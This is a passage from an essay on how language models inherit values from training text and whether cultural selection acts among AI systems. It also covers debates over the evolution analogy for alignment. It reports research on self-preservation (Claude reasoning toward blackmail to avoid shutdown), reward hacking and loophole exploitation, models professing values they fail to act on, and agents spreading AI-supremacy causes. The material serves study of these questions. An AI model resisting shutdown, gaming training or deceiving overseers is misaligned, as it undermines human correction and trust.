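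The models had all been through post-training, so their defaults may not come from pretraining. *Value Drifts* (2025) describes how post-training can shift a model's stance on immigration from neutral to supportive.

If a model takes values from its training text, models trained mainly in different languages should have different values. In *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) put 200 questions to GPT-4 and a Chinese model. GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and −1.05 for acceptance of hierarchy, while the Chinese model scored −0.89 and 0.76. The differences are in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak because the researchers asked each question only once, were inconsistent about which Chinese model they had used, and compared models that the two companies post-train differently. A proper test would pretrain otherwise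 identical models on different languages, as Tice and colleagues did with stories about AI.

### How this differs from a childhood

Children tend to copy people whom others admire, but prediction error takes no account of admiration. Suppose three-fifths of the people who write about some question support one side. If the model gives that side a probability of *q*, its average error is

−0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*),

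which is lowest when *q* is 0.6. The best predictor reproduces the split exactly. It neither exaggerates the majority, as a conformist would, nor favours the prestigious. A child also usually ends up holding one of the views, while the pretrained model can express either, depending on whose words it is predicting.

Prestige can still influence a model in another way. A model can learn from text which opinions tend to go with an educated, confident manner. Post-training selects a character with that manner, so the Assistant may express those opinions even if nobody chose them. This might help explain the Western defaults, although no experiment described here tests it.

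Post-training is more like an upbringing than pretraining is. People or other models score the Assistant's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, which is closer to the approval that Byrnes thinks shapes human values. But post-training follows pretraining, which has no real counterpart in childhood. In pretraining, the model is trained on most documents only once or a few times, and it cannot choose whom to learn from, ask what a writer meant or watch what the writer did next. Children spend years with a few people and can notice when those people's actions contradict what they teach.

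Text also gives a distorted picture of human life. People who write a lot influence it more than people who write nothing. An honest clerk's uneventful career leaves few records, while a fraud may lead to a trial, newspaper reports and a film. Fiction about machines is skewed in the same way, because few people would read a story about a computer that does the accounts correctly for thirty years. Cultural selection has therefore shaped the training text before any model learns from it.

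Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks the important difference between living things and language models is in their drives. Living things must constantly maintain themselves or die, and natural selection has given them drives that help them do so. Language models absorb human values from text but have no such drives and take their goals from users. He concludes that they have no motive to dominate people, and that the real task is to get them to apply their learned values intelligently.

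The blackmail experiments suggest that a language model can act to protect itself even without biological drives such as hunger or fear of death. In one case Kutasov and colleagues quote, Claude's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests, and it reasoned that it could not do so after being shut down. Human text is full of characters who protect themselves, often for the sake of a cause, and a model can act like them.

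### Whether later training overrides the inheritance

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This could erase most of what pretraining passed on. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained two copies of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AIs behaving either well or badly. A third copy received neither kind of document. All three then learned to solve math and coding problems, without any safety training.

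On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the models still differed in the expected direction, though by less. In most tests of realistic conversation, whether the documents had described good or bad behaviour made little difference. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made AI misbehaviour more salient, which could have helped the models learn to behave well.

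Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But they had chosen tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's tasks rewarded correct answers. The studies also used different documents and models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but inherited values may last better when later training supports them.

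Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when later training pushes the other way. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. They then took a model that had been through ordinary pretraining and trained it on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, followed by 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

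They repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the examples with ones in which only profit could explain the choice. The model now followed the charter 13 per cent of the time, but in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before. In another experiment, which used reinforcement learning, a model often cited the charter while reasoning and then picked the more profitable crew.

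So a model can profess a value it has learned from documents and fail to act on it. In another example, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used documents to teach a model that exploiting loopholes in its training tasks was compatible with being a good assistant. The model defended this belief even in debate, but learning to exploit loopholes still made its behaviour worse in other areas. Telling the model in its instructions that such exploits were acceptable prevented this.

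These results may underestimate what ordinary pretraining passes on. The charter belonged to an invented world and appeared late in training, whereas honesty and loyalty appear throughout human writing. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites research showing that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust.

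Inherited content probably matters most when later training is ambiguous. *Model spec midtraining* describes models that received identical fine-tuning but came to express different values because earlier documents had given different reasons for the behaviour that fine-tuning taught. The unaltered charter experiment fits this pattern.

Later training can also improve on what a model learns from human text. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic situations and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas they had not used for training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on examples of an assistant declining to do harm reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent, while examples in which it also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to 3 per cent.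 The researchers chose both the reasons and the conclusions, so the model's values were still not a product of its own reflection.

If reinforcement learning continues to grow, the human characters may become less important. Programs have learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, so goal-directed behaviour does not require imitating humans. A commenter on Anthropic's essay cited a scenario in which an honest assistant changes gradually as it trains on long tasks, keeping the word "honest" but stretching its meaning whenever honesty gets in the way. Anthropic says it did not find its theory less useful during 2025, when post-training expanded greatly, but it is unsure whether this will continue.

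### Familiar values and familiar villains

Anthropic finds it somewhat reassuring that models inherit human traits from the text they are trained on. If models behave dangerously, it expects the cause to be a familiar trait such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Human writing contains many examples of these traits, which help researchers recognize them inside a model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its models to have, also treats some human-like qualities as desirable.

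But well-meaning people also hunted witches in Trier. Human text contains arguments both for and against witch-hunting, and a model can reproduce either. No model in these experiments adopted a historical ideology by default. The experiments do show that a few examples can bring out a character with many traits that nobody asked for, so a developer who rewards zeal for one cause might also get other traits of a zealot.

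There is better evidence that models adopt existing ideas about AI. According to Anthropic, assistants at an early stage of post-training sometimes say that they want to take over the world to make as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers invented this goal as an example of how AI might go wrong, and it is now common in writing on the subject. It is very unlikely that a model would arrive at this goal by its own reasoning, or that its developers had rewarded it for having the goal. A model trained on text that never mentioned the example would almost certainly not express this goal, though it might still seek power for some other reason.

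## Whether selection continues among ideas carried by AI

A model that talks about making paperclips learned the idea from human text, where it became common through selection by people. Inheriting an idea does not make the model part of a second optimizer. A library also holds ideas that cultural selection favoured, but selection does not act on them while they sit on the shelves.

Selection continues among ideas carried by AI systems only if those ideas meet the same three conditions that apply to ideas carried by people. The ideas must differ between models or conversations, models must copy them closely enough for the differences to last, and some must spread faster because of their content. An ordinary chat does not meet the second condition, because what the model writes is not passed on unless someone saves it.

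An idea can spread beyond a conversation if the text ends up in the training data of later models, if other AI agents read it, or if users repost it. Developers can also carry ideas forward when they build a new model from an old one.

### What models do to a story

Psychologists have long studied how people pass on information by using a version of the telephone game, in which each person retells the previous person's story. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT-3 the material from five such studies. The model summarized a story, then summarized its own summary, then summarized the result. They ran each chain five times.

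In successive summaries, ChatGPT kept the kinds of detail that people keep. In a report on a running shoe, warnings such as a risk of sprained ankles were about 52 percentage points more likely to survive than other statements. Gossip and other social information had a 32-point advantage over the rest of a story, and details that fitted gender stereotypes had a 6-point advantage. When the original left it unclear whether someone was helping or stealing, the summaries usually described stealing or something equally bad. Most of the change happened in the first summary. ChatGPT has no body to protect, so Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute these preferences to the training text, which people had already filtered in the same way.

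Longer chains show where a text ends up. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 human texts, and asked the models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. For each property, such as how positive the text was, they fitted the line

final value = *I* + *s* × starting value.

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to *I*/(1 − *s*), called the attractor. With invented values of *I* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.2, the attractor is 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.3, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.58. In the real chains, rude or abusive language had the strongest attractors and disappeared almost immediately. Attractors were also stronger when the instructions gave the models more freedom.

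In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to run 100 chains of 100 steps for each text. A news article about library repairs began with 26 facts and ended with 8.8 on average, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, while expressions of doubt typically lasted a single step. Ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to "mathematical fact", but all ended up sounding moderately confident. An article with three views on data privacy kept fewer than one of them on average.

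Each of these chains contains only one version of the text at a time, so no version can outcompete another. They mostly show convergent transformation, the process by which Fang children fill in the same facts about ghosts without anyone teaching them. Details within a text do compete for space in a summary, and *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* counts such content biases as a form of cultural selection. For whole ideas, though, a strong attractor works against selection, because if every version turns into the same one after 20 retellings, there are no differences left to select among.

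### Text that returns as training data

In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes spoke as "Sydney", a volatile and manipulative character. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became available for training later models. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, reports that researchers could then easily get other companies' models to behave like Sydney, and concludes that the training loop had spread the character without human help. This conclusion is too strong, because users and journalists chose which conversations to publish. Also, a model that can act out Sydney when prompted does not necessarily behave that way by default.

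Training on model-written text can strengthen a majority view even if nobody prefers it. A perfect predictor would keep a 60–40 split as it is, but developers often generate text at a "temperature" below 1, a setting that makes likely words even likelier. At temperature *T*, odds of *o* between two options become

*o*^(1/*T*).

Suppose a single word decides which side a text supports, and human texts split 60–40. A model trained on those texts and sampled at a temperature of 0.8 raises the odds of the majority view from 1.5 to 1.66, so that view appears in 62 per cent of new texts. If each later model learns only from the previous model's texts, the majority view reaches 98 per cent after ten generations, which is mathematically a form of conformity. Fresh human text largely prevents this. If people who still split 60–40 write half of the training text in every generation, the majority view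 levels off at about 63 per cent.

Model collapse is the deterioration of models trained on their own output, in which rare words and constructions disappear. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether the theory of cultural evolution could predict its course. For each of two small models, they had the model write 50,000 passages, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, had that copy write the next 50,000, and continued for ten generations. They then measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammar.

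The models' score on this measure rose to 0.47 in the first three generations and fell to 0.31 by the tenth, whereas simple decay would only have lowered it. Experiments with human learners had suggested this pattern, in which repeated learning first makes a language more regular and then wears its structure away unless speakers need to be understood. Text that was artificially regular from the start gave a similar curve, so the early rise was not just the models tidying irregular human writing. Discarding the 30 per cent of passages that did worst on tests such as answering questions from the passage prevented the decline, but discarding 30 per cent at random did not.

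The last version of the experiment is a case of selection because passages varied, the useful ones survived, and the next model learned from them. Guo and colleagues supplied the filter, much as developers do when they clean training data. But they measured grammar, and their models received no new human text after the start. Whether a value would spread this way in ordinary training remains unknown.

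### Agents that read one another's messages

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether one AI agent could win others over to a cause. Six agents shared a programming project, but one had instructions to promote a cause instead. The causes included whale welfare, AI welfare, the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI. The researchers counted an agent as a convert if its own memory file contained clear advocacy of the cause by the end.

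The harmless causes generally spread better than the harmful ones. AI supremacy spread to some agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, but to none running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. When the first agent could contact only one other, the cause seldom spread beyond that agent. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions stopped nearly all transmission.

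In another experiment, agents met in pairs and afterwards lost everything except the files they had saved. The number of agents carrying an idea keeps growing only if each carrier passes it to more than one other on average. If one meeting in six passes the idea on, each carrier has to meet more than six agents. Some ideas survived ten meetings in a row, but many changed on the way. A message about how much AI depends on American technology became one about depending on the Linux operating system. A call for AI rights became only a promise to treat the next mind as real. Some of these diluted messages spread as well as the originals. The ideology survived better when agents copied a message word for word instead of paraphrasing it, as one would expect if selection needs accurate inheritance.

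All three conditions held in these experiments, but only because the researchers arranged it. They had a language model rewrite the opening messages over many rounds and kept the ones that spread best. This is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection, so the experiments are better evidence of what could happen among agents than of what already happens.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, is the largest natural test so far. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), its homepage came to display more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments, though Papadopoulos and colleagues put the number of agents interacting at its peak in the tens of thousands. The agents soon appeared to have founded a religion, Crustafarianism. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found clusters of posts that invoked "infinite context" and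 an "eternal prompt" and ended in "amen", and describes the doctrine as forming rapidly. Elsewhere on the site, three of the ten largest topics consisted of commands for creating digital tokens, and one promotional title appeared 413 times.

Nobody knows how much of the content on Moltbook was written by people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that anyone with an access key could post in the name of any registered agent. Harlan Stewart of MIRI found that several of the most widely shared screenshots, which had contributed to headlines about AI consciousness, were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the first three and a half days, could not verify that AI agents had written all the posts it analysed.

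Studies also disagree about whether the agents influenced one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents did not adapt to feedback or become more alike through interaction, and that no shared influences lasted. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that agents shift towards the kinds of post that attract upvotes. If the first finding is right, Moltbook had plenty of variation but very little copying. The prayers could then resemble one another because the models had learned from similar text and produced similar parodies of religion, or because a few people wrote many of them.

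### Users who repost what a chatbot wrote

In 2025 some chatbot users came to believe that they had awakened a conscious being. The characters they met often talked about spirals and recursion. Users posted these conversations online, sometimes with prompts meant to bring out the same character in other people's chats. They were carrying an idea between conversations, and had reason to pass on whatever had moved them most or worked most reliably. Of the four routes, this is probably the closest to selection outside a laboratory.

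But similar characters could also have appeared in many chats independently. When Papadopoulos and colleagues bred messages for their ability to spread, a vocabulary of resonance, mirrors and echoes kept emerging, along with talk of consciousness, largely regardless of the cause the message promoted. That suggests an attractor in the models themselves. (The posts from 2025 may also have entered the training data of the models they tested, in which case the likeness is partly inherited.)

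*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes users who believed their chatbot was sentient, and some of the conversations involved rituals. Such logs can show how a belief grew within one person's chats, but not whether it came from someone else's chats. To separate copying from independent invention, researchers would need to know which users had seen the posts, and whether users who hadn't seen them encountered spiral characters less often.

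### Developers who choose what to build on

Developers reuse the weights, data and methods of models that did well, so whatever those models had learned may carry over. They can spread a harmful trait unintentionally if it scores well on tests. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates this process with AI models that each hold a set of beliefs. Each belief has a test score and a separate real value, and "deceptive" beliefs score well but do harm. Models with higher scores contribute more to the next generation.

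In one version, good and deceptive beliefs have the same average score and neutral ones score lower, so selection removes neutral beliefs and leaves more of the other two kinds. When the deceptive group supplied 10 per cent of the initial beliefs, 32 per cent of the final ones were deceptive. The actual rise was smaller, because some beliefs from the neutral group also met Eicher's definition of deceptive, which put the starting share above 10 per cent. In a more elaborate version, deception fell significantly only when new beliefs kept arising, the tests kept changing and the evaluators became better at recognizing real value.

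The simulation used no real models, and its result depends on an assumption about how often harmful traits score as well as good ones. Real developers can also look for a harmful trait and train it away, whereas the simulated developers see only the score.

### Which conditions hold today

| Route | Do ideas pass between models? | Does their content affect how far they spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Later training data | Yes, mixed with human text | Yes for grammar, when researchers filter the text; unknown for values |
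| Agents reading messages | Yes, often inaccurately | Yes in arranged experiments; disputed on Moltbook |
| Users reposting | Yes, with people as go-betweens | Probably, but nobody has measured it |
| Developers' choices | Yes, through reused weights and data | Only simulations address this |

Variation is easy to find, and copying happens by every route. Evidence is missing for the third condition, differential success, and especially for its repetition over many rounds. None of these studies found a value that became common among AI systems by outcompeting other values without people choosing which ones spread. Continuing selection is therefore possible with present technology, and people already drive some of it, but there is no good evidence yet of a second optimizer operating among AI systems on its own.

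### Whether harmful ideas still need living people

In a 2025 paper summarized by Sahoo, Kulveit and his colleagues describe how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture. They argue that culture has stayed tolerable partly because it needed people to carry it. They compare this to the limit on how deadly a virus can become when it depends on human hosts. That limit does not apply to a virus that lives mainly in another species and only sometimes infects people. If ideas can live mainly in AI systems, they argue, the need to keep people alive no longer restrains those ideas. AI systems can also produce and test new variants much faster than people can learn to resist them.

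The limit on how much an idea can harm its followers was never strict, since the Xhosa prophecy ruined its believers within thirteen months. Removing the limit allows harmful ideas to spread but does not favour them. The ideas that spread best among AI systems might be the ones models repeat most readily, and most of these could have nothing to do with people. Selection favours harmful ideas only if the harm helps them spread, as it did when the deadliest witch-hunts attracted the most imitators. This could happen if, as Kulveit expects, the successful ideas are those that persuade people to spend their resources on spreading them through AI.

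In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts that the old limit would weaken once AI had replaced human labour, but he doubts that culture would turn against people. He argues that even if AI produces most of what people read and watch, people will decide what is in demand as long as they own most of the wealth. Those who adopt a harmful idea will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who flourish. This pressure would also apply to a culture that exists only among AI systems, because people would rather deal with systems that are good for them. Davidson does not consider the matter settled, and he concedes that very hostile cultures could evolve if people lost their wealth and legal protections.

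Kulveit answered that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely determines what consumers want. He pointed to anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have hardly any money but influence political debate among much richer Americans. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produce culture and so would still control its influence. But the owners might not use that control to protect anyone's values. Publishers, for example, already chase clicks at their readers' expense.

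Both are right about some kinds of harm. Davidson's safeguard depends on people noticing who is doing well, so it works best when the damage is quick and easy to trace. It did little to stop the spread of small families, because the people others copied were doing well by every measure except the number of their descendants. An idea that slowly led people to hand decisions to AI could spread the same way, through people who prospered by following it. Kulveit's answer is also limited. Culture can change what people want, but hunger, pain and the fear of death do not come from culture, and an idea that requires people to ignore them meets a good deal of resistance.

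Robin Hanson worries that selection among human cultures has become too weak, but he expects it to be stronger among digital minds. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he argues that they would be so easy to copy that competition would push their wages down to subsistence. Cultures with ruinous values would then fail, as poor societies once did. He adds that strict human control might prevent digital minds from forming cultures of their own, which he considers a drawback of AI safety efforts. But the selection he describes would favour values that help digital minds earn enough to survive, whether or not those values are good for people.

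For now, AI systems cannot preserve an idea without human help. People pay for the computers, decide which models to run and can delete an agent's memory. An idea that made models useless to their owners would probably not last long, but one that made models slightly more popular and slightly worse for their users might survive.

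## What a second optimizer does to the comparison with AI training

AI researchers who compare human evolution with AI training usually have one optimizer in mind for each, natural selection for human minds and training for the model. If cultural selection also determined much of what people want, humans had two optimizers, and the comparison may not hold.

With its steps written out, the argument is roughly this.

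1. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on people's genes, but the people it produced pursue other goals.
2. People reached those goals by reflecting on the drives that natural selection had given them.
3. Training likewise applies one criterion to a mind that will be able to reflect.
4. So a trained model may come to pursue goals that its training never rewarded.

Soares does not spell out step 2, and his own examples, condoms and good food, require only that appetites persist in new surroundings. But the argument needs something like step 2 for examples such as a monk or a revolutionary. Yudkowsky has mentioned cultural evolution alongside reflection as a reason why human behaviour diverged from genetic fitness, but did not separate the two.

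The cultural objection is to step 2. If most people take their ideologies from others, then they were led away from fitness largely by a search among ideas that had gone on for thousands of years. A model in training need not be part of any such search. Step 3 could then be true without supporting step 4, because the human result would not have come from one criterion and a reflecting mind.

How much a second optimizer weakens the comparison depends on what the comparison is used for. Some people use it only to show that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that pursue another, which requires only step 1. Others use it to show that reflection is what leads a mind away from its training, which also requires step 2. Still others use it as a precedent for a sudden jump in ability without a matching improvement in behaviour. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn", and it was the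 main subject of the published debate about culture.

### Lifetimes as training runs

In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2022) argued that one person's upbringing is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) Natural selection acted on people's values only indirectly, through genes that determine how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each person's values then formed through experience. Training adjusts the model itself, much as learning adjusts a brain. There are also billions of people to study, while the human species evolved only once. Pope gave evidence from human learning a weight of 60 per cent and evidence from evolution 4 per cent, though he later shifted much of the weight to experiments on AI.

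Pope also argued that natural selection could never have made people care about fitness itself. Selection requires variation, and no early human had the concept of inclusive fitness, so nobody could value it more than anyone else did. Developers have an easier task if the model can already represent what they want it to value, and pretrained models can represent many human values.

Pope (2023) added, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, that ancient and modern people are different training runs. A woman in Milan today formed her values in Milan, so the city is part of her training environment. The usual story instead treats the African savannah as the training environment and the modern city as the place where the finished mind is deployed. If her values differ from her ancestors' values, this shows that the same kind of learner turns out differently when it learns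 from different experiences, not that a finished mind changed its behaviour in new surroundings.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, found this less comforting than Pope did. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he pointed out that it makes a mind's goals depend heavily on the details of its training, and that developers will keep training more capable systems on new data with new techniques.

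Most of the difference between Milan and the savannah is cultural. On Pope's comparison, then, culture is a large part of the training data rather than a rival to training, so it matters how that data was produced. People in Milan learn from ideas that earlier people found worth repeating, whether or not those ideas helped anyone have descendants.

### Why human abilities grew so suddenly

Soares's precedent for a sharp left turn is humanity, which went from stone tools to Moon landings in very little evolutionary time. Pope thinks culture explains this completely. He says that in most animals, what an individual learns dies with it and only genetic changes accumulate, while people pass on part of what they learn.

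He estimates the difference by supposing that a brain makes two small updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. That gives

2 × 630 million ≈ 1.26 billion

updates per person per generation. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the shared culture, the equivalent of about 126,000 updates survives. Natural selection makes one update in the same time. Pope concludes that culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

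The inputs are guesses, but the conclusion that culture is much faster doesn't depend on their accuracy. If only a millionth of what people learn survived, culture would still be about 1,300 times faster, and genes would match it only if the share were around one in a billion. A bigger problem is that the estimate treats a change in one brain as equal to a generation of selection on a whole population, though Pope suspects the brain's update is worth more. The estimate also measures only how quickly information accumulates, not which goals the information serves.

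On this account, human abilities jumped because evolution had been wasting nearly everything that brains learned. Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development, where companies put most of their computing power into a single large training run. He grants that they train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last. Suppose it uses ten times as much. All the earlier models together then used

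1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

as much, so reusing all of that work would add only 11 per cent. To repeat what happened to humans, he argues, a developer would have to create a learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times more optimizing power than the process that built it, and let it run unsupervised.

Pope's essay drew several replies because it won first prize in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. Mowshowitz considered Pope's conditions far too strict. He argued that the learner need not be created deliberately or be a billion times stronger, only strong enough that supervision fails. Pope had allowed that AI might improve very quickly by doing AI research or by seeking out new training data. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like people working out how to teach and preparing lessons for their children, which is how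 Pope says humans made their jump. Pope had granted some resemblance, but he expected a smaller jump because AI has no similar store of wasted learning to release.

Mowshowitz also rejected the claim that evolution provides no evidence about AI. If civilization had developed steadily over millions of years and people had turned out to care mainly about their genes, we would surely find that reassuring. He therefore thinks observing the opposite should worry us at least a little.

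Bayes's rule shows what they disagree about. After we learn of the human jump, the odds that minds in general tend to make such jumps are

(the odds before) × (chance of a human jump if there is such a tendency) / (chance of one if there is not).

Pope answered that evolution's wastefulness made a human jump almost certain either way, so the ratio of the two chances is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. If the chances were 90 and 30 per cent, the odds would triple. How much we can learn from the human case therefore depends on how well we understand why the jump happened.

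In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Kulveit argued that nobody understands cultural evolution well enough to support Pope's conclusion. Other animals also pass on what they have learned, through teaching, imitation and changes to their surroundings. In two areas of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which is useful for copying. If simply passing on more information gave such an enormous advantage, it would be surprising that animals with these abilities had not already gained it.

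Kulveit suggests that the crucial change came when cultural variants began to spread from brain to brain, each reaching more than one new brain on average. This started a second search, which ran in many brains at once and continued after those brains died. It discovered fire, flexible language and trade between specialists, among other things, and it favoured different things from natural selection. To illustrate how sudden such a change can be, he imagines a world in which any ancestor who repeats a certain short phrase gains magical powers. People there could have been able to remember the phrase for ages before anyone happened to say it.

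He accepts that natural selection shapes brains roughly as training shapes a trained mind, but notes that selection kept brains mostly in line with genetic success in every species except ours. He denies that brains shape culture in the same way. A trainer scores a mind and adjusts it, but no brain does this to culture, since ideas pass through many brains and help to form each of them.

If Kulveit is right, the human jump is a poor precedent for what might happen inside a single training run, but a better one for what might happen once many AI systems exchange ideas. Kulveit thinks uncertainty about culture, if anything, makes sudden change more likely.

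In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes similarly objects that Pope counts only how much people transmit, when science also advanced because people selected better ideas and built on them. If people pass on only a ten-thousandth of what they learn, as Pope estimates, it matters a great deal which part they pass on.

### Whether people missed the target

Jacob Cannell disputes step 1. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he argues that humans are a spectacular success by evolution's measure, which he takes to be roughly the number of copies of a species' genes. He puts humans above 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. (With eight billion people and perhaps 200,000 chimpanzees, the ratio is 40,000.) He adds that if intelligence usually made species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of civilizations built by intelligent dinosaurs.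 The absence of such ruins proves little, because we would also find none if no earlier species had become intelligent enough to build them.

Most of those eight billion people owe their lives to farming, sanitation and medicine, all products of culture. Cannell's figure is therefore evidence that the second optimizer has so far greatly increased the number of copies of human genes, even though some ideas have reduced the fitness of the people who hold them.

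A critic who writes as TekhneMakre replied that natural selection does not always favour traits that make a species numerous. Suppose a gene gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but each copy slightly reduces the number of offspring everyone has. The gene will spread to the whole population even if the population shrinks. A gene with the opposite effects will disappear, although it would have made the species more numerous. So a large population does not show that people pursue what natural selection favoured.

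The two continued the argument in an October 2023 dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* Like Soares, TekhneMakre cited men's lack of interest in donating sperm, and added that people developed technology for their own reasons, with population growth as a side effect. Cannell answered that only results matter, and that predictions of future collapse assume what they are meant to prove. But a prediction based on what people already say they want isn't circular, though it may still be wrong, since cultures with large families could replace the others.

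TekhneMakre ended by giving up the word "misaligned", at least in its usual sense, because evolution has no plans for the future that anyone could betray. TekhneMakre instead called people "selection-misaligned", meaning that a process selected strongly for one thing and produced planners who pursue another. A being is "values-misaligned" if it acts against the goals of the agent that made it. The distinction improves step 1, which no longer needs to treat natural selection as a designer whose intentions were thwarted. It also means that human history can be evidence only of selection-misalignment, and not of whether a model with unintended goals would harm its makers.

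Large populations reassure Cannell because he expects the wide differences in how much individuals do for their genes to average out. He is much less confident about a single mind in control. He gives only a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the world would still score reasonably well on fitness if one medieval person had taken it over by magic.

Culture makes the averaging less reliable, because people who learn from one another tend to depart from fitness in the same direction. If *n* people's departures have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the spread of their average, as a fraction of the spread among individuals, is

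√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If 10,000 people vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is 1/100 of the standard deviation for one person. If the correlation between people is 0.25, the fraction is about one-half, and adding more people hardly reduces it. The worldwide fall in births is a departure from genetic fitness that many people share in this way. Thousands of copies of one AI model would probably have even more in common than people do.

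Kaj Sotala argued later in 2023 that fitness was never the target of natural selection. He imagined a moth breeder who prefers pale moths, so the gene variant for pale wings leaves 45 copies for each original, while the variant for dark wings leaves 32.5. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths, but the breeder is selecting for colour, not the numbers. Natural selection likewise favoured particular traits, including desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them. Most people still have these desires.

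Sotala denies that contraception suddenly broke the link between desire and offspring. Foragers have long limited their families by killing or abandoning infants, so the number of children people raised never depended on the desire for sex alone. People have always weighed children against other things, and how they weigh them changes with circumstances. If Sotala is right, training a model steadily for one trait may be more reliable than the story about fitness suggests.

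Sotala is right that selection gave people a collection of desires rather than a desire for fitness. But fitness is more than a measurement, since differences in fitness can explain why a population changes. English moths became darker when soot blackened the trees and paler again when the air cleared, because the better-hidden moths left more offspring each time. Sotala's account is also more convincing for appetites than for ideologies, which people usually have to learn from others.

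*The evolution argument sucks* (2026) argues that direct evidence about AI models should now count for far more than any analogy, just as someone estimating how many people will die in a particular war should study that war, not the average of all wars. The essay adds that genes specify a general design that develops into many different brains, while training produces one particular mind. Genes' failure to give every brain the same abstract goal is therefore weak evidence that training will fail.

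The essay accepts only that a process can select by one criterion and produce a mind with a different goal. A commenter replied that this point never depended on evolution, because knowing that a complicated system scores well does not tell us how it does so or what it will do elsewhere. The cultural objection does not undermine this modest use of the comparison, which makes no claim about how people got their goals. But we can infer little from the human case about how often selection produces such a mismatch, especially if it took two optimizers to produce the human one.

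### What reflection has to work with

Byrnes thinks evolution is a poor analogy for building AI, so he replaces it with a story about a designer called Ev. She gives humans their drives 100,000 years ago, tests them in Africa and returns today, when much of what she finds would surprise her.

Some of the surprises, such as ice cream and video games, require only old appetites and no reflection. Others, such as caring intensely about the position of Jupiter or having exactly the right tattoo, come from culture. The best support for step 2 comes from people who dislike their own drives and change them. They take Ozempic to reduce hunger, Adderall to improve attention and hormones to avoid pregnancy.

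Even these people rely on culture. Nobody could invent Ozempic alone, and someone who wants to be thinner may have learned that wish from others. Reflection can still lead a person to take the drug, but it starts from standards and options that other people provided, as well as from innate drives.

The same is true of more abstract goals. In a discussion of Pope's 2022 essay, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that human values are easy to learn because they concern things people get frequent feedback on, like food, love and revenge. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked how this could explain the philosopher Nick Bostrom's goal that humanity not waste the resources of the distant future. Bostrom could not find out within his lifetime whether he had succeeded. Dai suggested that some people may simply value following philosophical arguments to their conclusions.

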